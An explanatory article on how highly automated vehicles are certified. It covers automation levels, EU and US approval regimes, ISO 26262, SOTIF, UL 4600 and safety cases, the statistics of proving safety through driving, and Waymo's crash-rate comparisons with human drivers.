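# Certifying highly automated vehicles: testing, safety certificates and what happens when the software changes

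## What does it mean to certify a highly automated vehicle?

A highly automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can do all of the driving itself, at least in some places and conditions, without constant human supervision. Certification is the formal step that lets such a vehicle onto the market, in which an authority, an independent assessor or the manufacturer declares that it meets stated safety requirements. Ordinary cars have been certified in some form for decades. Their certificates cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, and the state deals with the quality of the driving separately, by licensing drivers. In a highly automated vehicle the driving is part of the product, so the certificate has to cover that too.

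Suppose a manufacturer builds an electric shuttle with twelve seats and no steering wheel, and a city wants to run it on a fixed four-kilometre route between the railway station and the hospital. The shuttle carries cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). It never exceeds 30 km/h, runs from six in the morning until ten at night and stays in the depot when it snows. On the way it passes two sets of traffic lights and a pedestrian crossing outside a school. Staff in a control room can send it advice but cannot steer it. Like this shuttle, the highly automated vehicles that Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, found in operation typically kept to predefined routes, low speeds or both.

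### What the vehicle does, and where

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, sets out the usual scale of automation, from Level 0 to Level 5. At Levels 0 to 2 a person drives. A Level 2 feature may handle steering and speed together, but the driver still has to watch the road and correct it. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task. A Level 3 system can still alert a person to take over, but it has to keep driving for at least several seconds while that person gets ready. A Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to a stable stop by itself when a part fails or conditions go beyond its limits. A Level 5 system can do the same on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage. The shuttle, confined to its route, is Level 4. A level describes a feature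 and not a car, since the same car may offer Level 2 on country roads and Level 3 in motorway queues.

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task at Levels 3 to 5. That task includes steering, braking, watching the road and signalling, but not choosing the destination. Engineers commonly break an ADS's work into four steps: sense, predict, plan and act. As the shuttle nears the school, its sensors pick up a small shape at the kerb and the software classifies it as a child. The software then estimates where the child could be over the next few seconds, including the middle of the road. It plans a path and a speed that leave room to stop, and the brakes carry out the plan. The system repeats these steps many times a second.

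Errors in one step of this chain carry over to the next. If the software mistakes the child for a litter bin, it will predict no movement, and the planner and brakes will act on that prediction even if they work perfectly. *New approaches for automated vehicles certification* (Galassi and Lagrange, 2020) describes a finer division into six layers, from access to information through to action. Engineers in the German research project PEGASUS used these layers to trace how a failure in one of them leads to a crash. They wanted to know which layer each test exercises so that they could drop or merge tests that repeat one another.

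The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions for which the developer has designed the system. The shuttle's ODD consists of the mapped route, the 30 km/h limit, the operating hours and the absence of snow. It might also include working traffic lights and a minimum visibility. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* treats the level and the ODD together as the developer's promise to the public about what a feature can do.

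Marko and colleagues argue that nobody can define an operational design domain (ODD) completely, because anything physically possible can happen inside it. Their example is the motorway, one of the most orderly traffic settings, where a cyclist or pedestrian may turn up even though the law bans them. Similarly, the shuttle's designers can list the school crossing but not everything that will ever be on it.

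### Who signs, and under what rules

In the EU, a manufacturer needs a public authority's approval before it may sell a vehicle. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) defines type approval as the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the legal requirements. The authority usually judges the design from a specimen. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle it builds, stating that the vehicle matches the approved type.

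Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019), in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, explain how certification works for a conventional car. The manufacturer submits a single production sample. A test service checks its brakes, emissions, noise and other systems one by one against the relevant rules. The approval body then confirms that the sample matches the specifications in the separate approvals and issues the certificate, without any further test of the whole vehicle.

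That procedure suits a brake, which does much the same thing every time, but an ADS faces a huge variety of situations. Galassi and Lagrange, writing for the European Commission's research centre, concluded that a few simple physical tests would no longer be enough. The rules that now apply to the shuttle, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), therefore combine tests with an assessment of the manufacturer's documentation, which must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. Under the regulation, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service within the same ODD.

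The European Commission's rules cover vehicles on a predefined route with fixed start and end points, so the shuttle qualifies. They do not give permission to run a bus service, because member states keep the right to regulate how such vehicles operate in local transport. They also do not open a mass market, because they allow at most 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year across the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has started to lift that limit for cars that park themselves, but it still applies to the shuttle.

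In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own products. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, explains in its *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2016) that it does not approve vehicles. Manufacturers must take "reasonable care" when they certify that their products meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the agency checks afterwards. At the time of the guidance, it was buying more than 100 vehicles a year and running more than 500 performance tests on them, and it could order a recall if it found a violation or a safety defect. It argues that this system is cheaper and faster than government testing before sale, but a faulty vehicle may already be in traffic when the agency finds the fault.

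Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are law, unlike most documents that engineers call standards. SAE International states that use of its taxonomy is entirely voluntary. ISO 26262, the international standard on the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, is also voluntary. Lawmakers still borrow from voluntary standards, as the Commission did when it adopted SAE International's definition of the ODD almost word for word, and a carmaker may refuse to buy from a supplier that ignores them.

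### From requirement to test

Two words recur in all of this and are easy to confuse. Verification asks whether the engineers have built the system according to its specification. Validation asks whether the specification is right. Koopman and colleagues, who observe that no universally accepted line had separated the terms, define validation as a check that the specification is complete and accurate. They reserve certification for the legal recognition, by an authority, that a product complies. (American self-certification does not fit that last definition, since no authority recognises anything in advance.)

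The shuttle shows why the difference matters. Suppose the specification requires it to stop for anyone standing on the school crossing. The engineers test this a thousand times and the shuttle stops every time, so verification has succeeded. But nobody thought of a child on a scooter who speeds out from behind a parked van and reaches the crossing when the shuttle is only five metres away. The software meets its specification, but the specification doesn't cover this case, so more tests against it would never reveal the problem.

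Car engineers organise this work using the V model. They write requirements down the left arm of the V, starting with the whole vehicle and ending with individual pieces of code. They test up the right arm in the reverse order, checking each level against the requirement at the same height on the left.

At 30 km/h, the shuttle approaching the crossing covers 8.3 metres per second. If the brakes take effect one second after a person comes into view, the shuttle travels 8.3 metres before it starts to slow. If it then slows by 3 metres per second every second, which is about as hard as standing passengers will tolerate, it needs another 11.6 metres to stop (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). The total is roughly 20 metres. The goal of not hitting people thus becomes a requirement to recognise a person 20 metres away, which in turn sets requirements for the parts.

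| Level of the V | Left arm: requirement for the shuttle | Right arm: matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Do not hit a person on the crossing | Runs with the complete shuttle on a track and on the route |
| System | Recognise a person at 20 metres; brake within one second | Tests of sensors, computer and brakes working together |
| Software | Report every person in view, with position and speed, ten times a second | Tests of the complete software on the shuttle's computer, with recorded or simulated sensor data |
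| Software architecture | Perception module passes positions to the planner in metres, in an agreed format | Tests of the modules in combination |
| Unit | A function computes the stopping distance from speed and delay | Tests of that function alone |

Code sits at the bottom of the V. Most of the right arm is verification, but the top is validation, where engineers must ask whether the goals themselves suit real streets. The scheme assumes that someone can specify what each part must do, which is hard for software that learns from examples.

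### Grading the danger

Some parts need more safety work than others, so ISO 26262 grades hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). An analyst considers a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rates three things. Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that people may well not survive. Exposure runs from E1 to E4 according to how often the vehicle is in the situation, with E4 meaning more than about a tenth of operating time. Controllability runs from C1, where nearly every driver or other person involved could avert the harm, to C3, where fewer than nine in ten could.

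The standard combines the three ratings in a table that is equivalent to adding them. A total of ten gives ASIL D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

If a shuttle's automatic brakes fail as somebody steps onto the crossing, an analyst might well rate severity S3, because the person could die, and exposure E4, because the shuttle spends much of its day among pedestrians. In a car with an attentive driver who has a foot near the pedal, controllability could be C1, which brings the sum to eight, or ASIL B. The shuttle has no driver or pedal, so controllability worsens to C3, the sum rises to ten, and the same failure is rated ASIL D.

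The grade stays with the requirement down the V and determines how rigorously the engineers must work. For a software unit at ASIL D, for instance, the standard strongly recommends tests that show each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For ASIL A, it mainly recommends that the tests run every statement at least once. The grading starts from malfunctions, so it helps little with the case of the child behind the van, where nothing has broken.

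### The safety case

A safety case is the document that explains why the test reports and ASIL grades, taken together, justify putting the shuttle on the road. It is needed because the reports and grades do not amount to a judgement by themselves. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the UN's new global rules for automated driving, describes the safety case as a "structured, evidence-based argument" that a vehicle is safe enough for the market.

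A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is a statement about the vehicle, for example that a shuttle poses no more risk on its route than a minibus with a human driver. This is too broad to test, so the manufacturer divides it into narrower claims, such as that the shuttle stops for people on the school crossing. The evidence for that narrower claim might consist of braking trials on a track, 50,000 simulated approaches to the crossing and a survey of sight lines along the kerb. The argument connects the evidence to the claim. Here, the manufacturer has to explain why a shuttle that recognises people at 20 metres and brakes as it did on the track will also stop in time outside the school.

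Assessors tend to find the weak points in the argument. The simulated approaches are useful evidence only if simulated children move roughly as real ones do, and the track results carry over only if the road surface at the crossing is comparable. A good safety case needs both strong evidence and a sound argument.

### What the certificate covers

An approval applies to a vehicle as the manufacturer describes it in the application. The Commission requires this description to include the ODD, the control units, the sensors and where they sit on the vehicle, the actuators, the maps and positioning equipment, an outline of the software architecture, the safety concept, and the normal, critical and failure scenarios that the manufacturer selected for testing. The manufacturer also defines an identification number for the software that is relevant to the approval. Two vehicles belong to the same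 type only if they do not differ in the design of the ADS or in any vehicle features that significantly influence its performance.

The shuttle's approval therefore covers this model, with these sensors in these positions and this version of the software, say 1.0, on the route and in the conditions set out in the declared ODD. It does not cover a second route across town, even an easier one.

The evidence can also become outdated, even if the certificate has no expiry date. The braking trials, simulations and kerb survey reflect the streets and traffic rules at the time they were done. Marko and colleagues point out that new traffic signs and rules keep arriving after a vehicle has gone on sale, along with newly discovered errors and security holes, so manufacturers have to keep changing vehicles that are already in use. If the city moves the hospital stop, or the manufacturer replaces version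 1.0 with version 1.1, the shuttle in service no longer quite matches the one described in the file.

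## Where do existing safety standards fall short?

ISO 26262 was written for cars with drivers. In 2016 Philip Koopman, a software-safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Wagner examined what happens when a developer applies the standard's V model to a driverless vehicle. Their paper, *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, starts from the premise that road driving alone cannot prove such a vehicle safe, because by their estimate it could take more than a billion hours. Developers therefore need a process like the V model, which builds confidence from many kinds of documents and tests. Koopman and Wagner found five difficulties in using it for driverless vehicles.

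### Where the V model breaks

A conventional car relies on its driver as a safety mechanism that nobody has to design. ISO 26262 accounts for the driver at the top of the V, where analysts rate controllability before they set an ASIL. Without a driver, the cautious rating is always C3, which raises the ASIL of many failures, as it did for the shuttle's brakes. Some failures that previously needed only ordinary quality management now receive an ASIL. The driver also handles whatever else goes wrong on a trip, without a written requirement. For the shuttle, someone has to specify how it should respond to smoke in the cabin, a burst tyre or a police officer who waves it through a red light.

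The requirements also have to be complete. Nobody tests a situation that they leave out, as happened with the child on the scooter. Engineers can write a nearly complete list for a brake or an airbag. Koopman and Wagner thought this impractical for driving in general, where the list would have to cover bad weather, missing signs, local driving habits, animals on the road, and combinations of these. They suggested that developers start with a narrow ODD and widen it in stages, which shortens the list but still leaves it incomplete.

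Testing on the right arm also relies on a test giving the same result each time. Many path planners generate random candidate paths and pick the best, so the shuttle may pass a parked van slightly differently on every run. Testers then struggle to recreate the conditions of a failure. The correct result is also hard to define, because waiting behind the van and creeping past it may both be fine. If the planner fails once in a thousand attempts, a team that repeats the scenario a hundred times still has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. Engineers can keep the random numbers the same when they test the planner by itself, but in the complete vehicle, small differences in light and sensor noise still make the results vary.

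The lower left arm of the V model requires a written design between a requirement, such as "recognise a person at 20 metres", and the finished code. Machine learning replaces that design with a training set, a large collection of labelled examples from which the software works out its own rules. Those rules may depend on coincidences in the data. If most of the children recorded at the school crossing wore yellow safety vests, the software may have learned to look for yellow vests, and an engineer who inspects the millions of numbers inside the network will not see that. Koopman and Wagner concluded that developers have to validate training data as carefully as they would requirements, and that retraining a component can invalidate earlier testing.

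The last difficulty is handling faults. When a driver-assistance feature breaks, the usual remedy is to switch it off and hand control to the driver. The shuttle has no driver, so its design must be fail-operational, which means that it keeps working safely after a fault, perhaps in a reduced mode. This changes the system design on the left arm. Two computers that check each other can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which of them is wrong, so designers need a third computer, or two that can each reliably detect their own faults. The right arm also needs more testing, because a part can fail at any point in any manoeuvre and testers have to try a reasonable sample of the combinations. Koopman and Wagner noted that the backup can be simpler than the main system, because it only has to last the few minutes the vehicle needs to reach a safe place.

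### What ISO 26262 expects of software

Koopman and Wagner looked at the V model as a whole. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) goes through the standard part by part and finds that an assessor would have to treat a trained model differently from a program in two of the ten parts, Part 3 on hazard analysis and Part 6 on software.

Part 6 depends on the V model's chain of specifications, which lets an assessor trace a piece of code back to the hazard it is meant to prevent. A training set breaks this chain because its examples never cover every case. Salay and colleagues doubted that anyone could write the missing specification for a task such as recognising a pedestrian. They cited psychological research suggesting that rules capture such human categories only in part and that people also rely on examples. They proposed requiring full specifications and ordinary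 programming wherever the task allows it, and accepting partial specifications for perception. For instance, a rule that no pedestrian is over nine feet tall would filter out some false detections, but it would not help the software detect pedestrians it misses.

ISO 26262 also expects a stable architecture of small units, each with its own job, that engineers can understand and test separately. Some developers instead use end-to-end learning, training a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. Such a network has no units in the standard's sense. An analyst may find something like a lane detector inside it, but that structure emerged in training and can change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data. Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard not encourage end-to-end learning.

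Salay and colleagues then turned to the detailed methods in Part 6, which lists 75 software techniques, 34 of which apply to individual units. Assuming that developers used machine learning only within units, they sorted the 34 by whether an engineer could use them on a trained model. About 40 per cent did not apply. One of these is a rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, which is irrelevant to a network because it has no variable names. Other techniques would need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code together. Techniques that use only inputs and outputs carried over unchanged, as did fault injection, in which testers damage the component on purpose, here by cutting links in the network or altering its weights. But most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over were for the lower ASILs, so developers had the least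 guidance where the danger was greatest.

Salay and colleagues saw no need, however, to change the standard's analysis of failures, because a trained model fails as a program does, by giving a wrong output for some input. Their counts refer to the 2011 edition. The current edition, whose software volume is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), keeps the same focus on malfunctions and excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has broken. *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (November 2025), a review, still finds that processes such as ISO 26262 do not directly account for the uncertainty that learned perception brings.

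### The standards written since

Four later documents are meant to fill these gaps, three from ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and one from the American standards body UL.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), numbered ISO 21448 and usually called SOTIF, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction. They can come from an incomplete specification, as with the shuttle, or from a sensor or algorithm that is inadequate for the task, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse and hazards caused by remote operators, but not cyberattacks or faults that fall under ISO 26262. The developer looks for conditions that expose these weaknesses, reduces the risk, evaluates the remaining risk, recommends whether to release the vehicle and monitors it in service.

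ISO 21448 provides a framework for this argument, but the developer still has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and when to stop searching for unknown hazards. Milin Patel, Rolf Jung and Marzana Khatun doubt how useful the framework is for AI-driven systems, which can behave unpredictably on real roads. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which summarises their working paper, they also criticise existing studies of SOTIF for relying on narrow examples and very specific datasets, though this is a problem with the evidence about the standard more than with the standard itself.

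UL 4600 addresses vehicles that operate without human supervision, and its central requirement is a safety case. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), called for the case to be built from claims and to cover essentially everything relevant to the vehicle's safety. It gave developers long lists of topics to consider, called prompts. The standard sets no test that a vehicle must pass. Koopman, who had contributed much of the content, told Mobility Engineering shortly after publication that UL 4600 standardises the safety case and not the vehicle (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*). In the same article, Nat Beuse of Uber's self-driving unit warned that "anybody who picks up UL 4600 has work to do".

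An independent assessor has to review the safety case, but may work for the company that built the vehicle. According to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, this assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team judge its technical substance. This lets developers avoid showing trade secrets to outsiders, but it leaves the hardest technical questions to people who have a stake in the answers.

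ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), tailors and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI components in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", a less settled kind of document than a full international standard. Much of it concerns data. Developers write requirements for their datasets, design them, verify and validate them, and maintain them over the years, which gives the training set some of the discipline that the V model applies to a specification. An annex discusses how to identify software units inside a neural network, where Salay and colleagues had seen a clash with ISO 26262. However, the introduction says that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because applications vary too widely and the technology moves too fast. Each project therefore has to build its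 own assurance argument, much like a safety case for the AI part of the vehicle.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), numbered ISO/TS 5083, covers the whole system for Levels 3 and 4, including design, verification, validation and the management of changes once the vehicle is in service. Of the four standards, it deals most directly with how much risk is acceptable, a number the others leave open. Developers have to define risk acceptance criteria, the thresholds for acceptable risk. ISO offers a quantitative criterion, but only under the heading "example solution", so developers may choose another. Vehicles already in operation or under development when the document was published are exempt.

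| Document | Current edition | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (malfunctions) | Second, December 2018 | Third edition in draft |
| ISO 21448 (hazards without a malfunction) | First, June 2022 | Marked for revision |
| UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), UL 4600 (safety case) | Third, March 2023 | No newer edition published |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI components) | First, December 2024 | Marked for revision |
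| ISO/TS 5083 (the whole ADS) | First, April 2025 | Marked for revision |

The third edition of ISO 26262 should cover machine learning. In January 2024 the testing and certification company UL Solutions (2024) expected it to adapt Part 6 to learned components and to appear in 2027. By July 2026 the consultancy Omnex (2026) expected publication in the second quarter of 2028 and still listed the validation of machine learning as a gap the committees had to close. Until the new edition appears, developers have to combine an eight-year-old standard for malfunctions with newer documents that mostly describe how to argue that a system is safe.

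### Pass marks or reviewed arguments

Regulators disagree with one another, and with carmakers, about whether an argument for a vehicle's safety is enough. American law leans towards measurement. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) grouped functional safety, SOTIF and UL 4600 as "process measures", separate from "engineering measures". The dispute intensified in early 2026, when NHTSA asked for comments on the UN's draft global regulation for automated driving. According to the agency's Federal Register notice, the draft required manufacturers to submit a valid safety case.

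The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the manufacturers of most vehicles sold in the United States, supported the UN draft but opposed copying it into federal standards. Its main argument is legal. Congress requires those standards to be objective and measurable so that manufacturers can check whether their own vehicles comply, but the draft requires an ADS to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" without defining that driver or a method of comparison. The Alliance also argues that rules about a company's internal processes don't guarantee a minimum level of safety on the road, because their effect depends on the people who apply them, and that a third-party reviewer only adds another person's judgement. It would prefer performance metrics and acceptance criteria based on scenarios, meaning described sequences of traffic events.

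Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer group that does not share carmakers' interest in lighter paperwork, made a similar point about the human benchmark. It regards comparison with a human driver as foundational, but says objective criteria are also needed so that manufacturers and NHTSA can check compliance.

The weakness in the carmakers' position is that they do not have the pass marks either. The Alliance describes a measurable human benchmark as an active area of research and warns against writing one into law too early. The UN draft says that an ADS "shall not cause collisions", which the Alliance considers unachievable, given blocked sensors and the physics of braking. It wants regulators to build such provisions around "unreasonable risk" instead, which is a more realistic goal but not one they can measure directly.

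Defenders of the safety case argue that driving is too varied for a list of tests fixed in law, which would cover only the situations its drafters thought of. Regulators writing such a list would face the problem of endless requirements that Koopman and Wagner describe for engineers. A manufacturer could also tune its vehicle to the tests. A safety case requires the manufacturer to explain why its evidence covers a particular vehicle on particular roads, and reviewers can challenge that explanation.

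Critics also doubt that a single number can express what people mean by safe. The post *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* accepts a lower rate of severe harm as a starting point, then imagines a robotaxi that hits a child on a sled in a crosswalk because its makers had treated sleds as a rare case. Good average figures would not reassure many people after that. Robotaxis that block fire engines raise a similar problem, since the harm may never appear in the vehicle's own crash record. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025), Koopman also criticizes the prevailing definition of safety. He compares the "absence of unreasonable risk" in ISO 26262 to food that is merely not poisonous, when people want food that is fit to eat.

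The charge of subjectivity is harder to answer, and defenders of the safety case have tried to answer it by tightening the review. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman says that assessors of life-critical systems need accreditation from an outside body, and asks whether a negative assessment blocks a release or is only filed. He has also published a proposal, listed in *Autonomous System Safety*, for making UL 4600 "objective and repeatable" enough for regulators. The Center for Auto Safety (2025), an American consumer-safety group, has drawn up a checklist of yes-or-no questions for authorities that approve driverless services, including whether the vehicle has passed a safety case audit by qualified independent auditors.

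A checklist of this kind makes it easy to confirm that an audit took place, but two auditors could still disagree on whether a thousand simulated scooters are enough, so the Alliance's objection is partly right. It is weakened by the fact that the alternative is not ready. For now, fixed tests can set a minimum for behaviour that is easy to measure, such as stopping from 30 km/h for a dummy on the school crossing, and a reviewed argument has to cover the rest. The European Commission's rules for the shuttle already combine the two in roughly this way.

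If regulators wanted one pass mark for the whole vehicle, the obvious candidate would be a crash rate lower than that of human drivers. Koopman, writing to a mailing list of safety engineers in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), gave reasons for caution about such comparisons. Each software update and each change in the surroundings may invalidate evidence from earlier driving, and companies have an incentive to select favourable data. The human crash rate is also hard to establish because it varies widely with many factors.

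## How much driving would it take to prove a vehicle safe?

A crash rate can serve as a pass mark only if it can be measured. Serious crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes a very large amount of driving, and a short formula gives the minimum.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability p of failing in every kilometre. Its chance of getting through one kilometre without a failure is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n kilometres is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester wants n to be large enough that such a vehicle would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p.

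If a vehicle drives 3/p kilometres without failing, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is no higher than p per kilometre. This means that a vehicle with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that this vehicle has a 95 per cent chance of being safe.

The rule assumes that failures in different kilometres are independent. Real failures can cluster, as in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when many driverless taxis froze at intersections at once. The rule also assumes that the test driving is representative, so kilometres driven on dry mornings are weak evidence of safety on foggy nights. Finally, it assumes that the vehicle stays the same throughout, so the count of kilometres has to start again after a change to its software or surroundings.

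Simon Burton, then at the car-parts maker Bosch, applied the rule to ordinary collisions in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020). He used German crash statistics, which gave an average of 3.85 million km between collisions. Three times that is about 11.5 million km. If the shuttle between the station and the hospital covers 240 km a day, it would need about 131 years to drive that far.

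*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, used the rate of road deaths to calculate the distance needed. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

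Koopman and Wagner set a much stricter target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a million cars that each drive an hour a day would have a catastrophic failure about every 1,000 days on average. Showing that a vehicle meets the target takes about three billion hours of driving without a catastrophic failure. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical test fleet of 100 vehicles, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, gives a common basis for comparing the three cases.

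| Claim to support | Failure-free driving needed | Time for the 100-vehicle fleet |
|---|---|---|
| No more than one collision per 3.85 million km | 11.5 million km | 4 months |
| No more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |
| No more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 3,400 years |

These are minimum figures because they allow no failures. If one death occurs during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Two deaths raise it to about 580 million. Accepting less confidence shortens the test. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes use 50 per cent confidence for components, which would reduce the fatality test to about 64 million miles. However, a vehicle exactly as deadly as the benchmark would then pass half the time.

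### Showing that a vehicle beats human drivers

The 3/p rule only gives an upper limit on a failure rate. Most people want to know whether the vehicle is better than a human driver, and finding out usually takes far more driving, because the tester has to tell two similar failure rates apart.

If a fleet's true death rate were 20 per cent below the human one, it would be expected to have about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with about 54 for human drivers. A count of 43 varies by six or seven in either direction by chance, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a test of that length would detect the improvement only half the time. To detect it four times out of five, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles. If the improvement were only 5 per cent, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

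The calculation treats the human rate as known and fixed, but many crashes go unreported and the rate changes over time. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but NHTSA put it at 1.19 for 2024, as cited in Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. Allowing for uncertainty in both the human rate and the automated vehicle's rate increases the required test distance further.

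*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises such estimates, including Kalra and Paddock's, for using the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low crash counts. This matters little when 43 deaths are expected, but it is more serious when the vehicle is far safer than human drivers, because the expected count may then be one or two.

Large differences also take much less driving to detect than small ones, particularly in common events. Kalra and Paddock estimated that detecting a 20 per cent improvement in reported injuries would take 161 million miles. No fleet had driven nearly that far in 2016, but one has since passed it.

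### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It drove those miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In September Waymo said its vehicles had been in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes.

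Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires of every operator, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the same counties, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because crash rates vary widely within a city. Both rates count crashed vehicles per mile. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make the driverless fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

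| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The benchmark for injuries includes a correction for the 32 per cent of human injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74 per cent lower than the benchmark. The benchmarks for the other two outcomes have no such correction, which probably favours the human drivers.

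Even a modest distance can be enough to show differences this large. In Atlanta, Waymo had about seven injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 55. The evidence is less clear for some types of crash. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, but that difference could be due to chance.

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure requires a record without deaths, and Waymo vehicles had been in two fatal crashes by 127 million miles. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman said Waymo would need a billion miles before anyone knew how its fatality rate compared with that of human drivers. The arithmetic supports his estimate, because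 at one death per 80 million miles, human drivers would have 12 or 13 deaths in a billion miles, so six or fewer would show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet was safer.

### What outside researchers object to

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers took the crash reports that driverless-car companies filed between 2021 and 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes. They judged that an ordinary driver would have reported 22 per cent of the remaining 736 to the police. Waymo's driverless vehicles accounted for 64 of these reportable crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places. Their injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower,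 almost the same reduction as Waymo's own figure.

The institute's results varied more by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though on a small sample. The institute also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not miles driven, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so nobody can calculate a comparable rate for its competitors.

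Other researchers doubt that Waymo's figures measure the right thing. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects several of their objections, including one from Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, who pointed out that Waymo had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so this does not undermine the comparison, but it limits where the result applies. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to step in. The 82 per cent figure covers no freeways, and it does not show how the cars perform in snow, which the five areas rarely get.

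Koopman raised the problem of empty vehicles. About half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, which would lower the injury figures because fewer people are on board to be hurt. But an airbag deploys whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82 per cent. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper, adds that most people seriously injured on city streets are pedestrians or motorcyclists.

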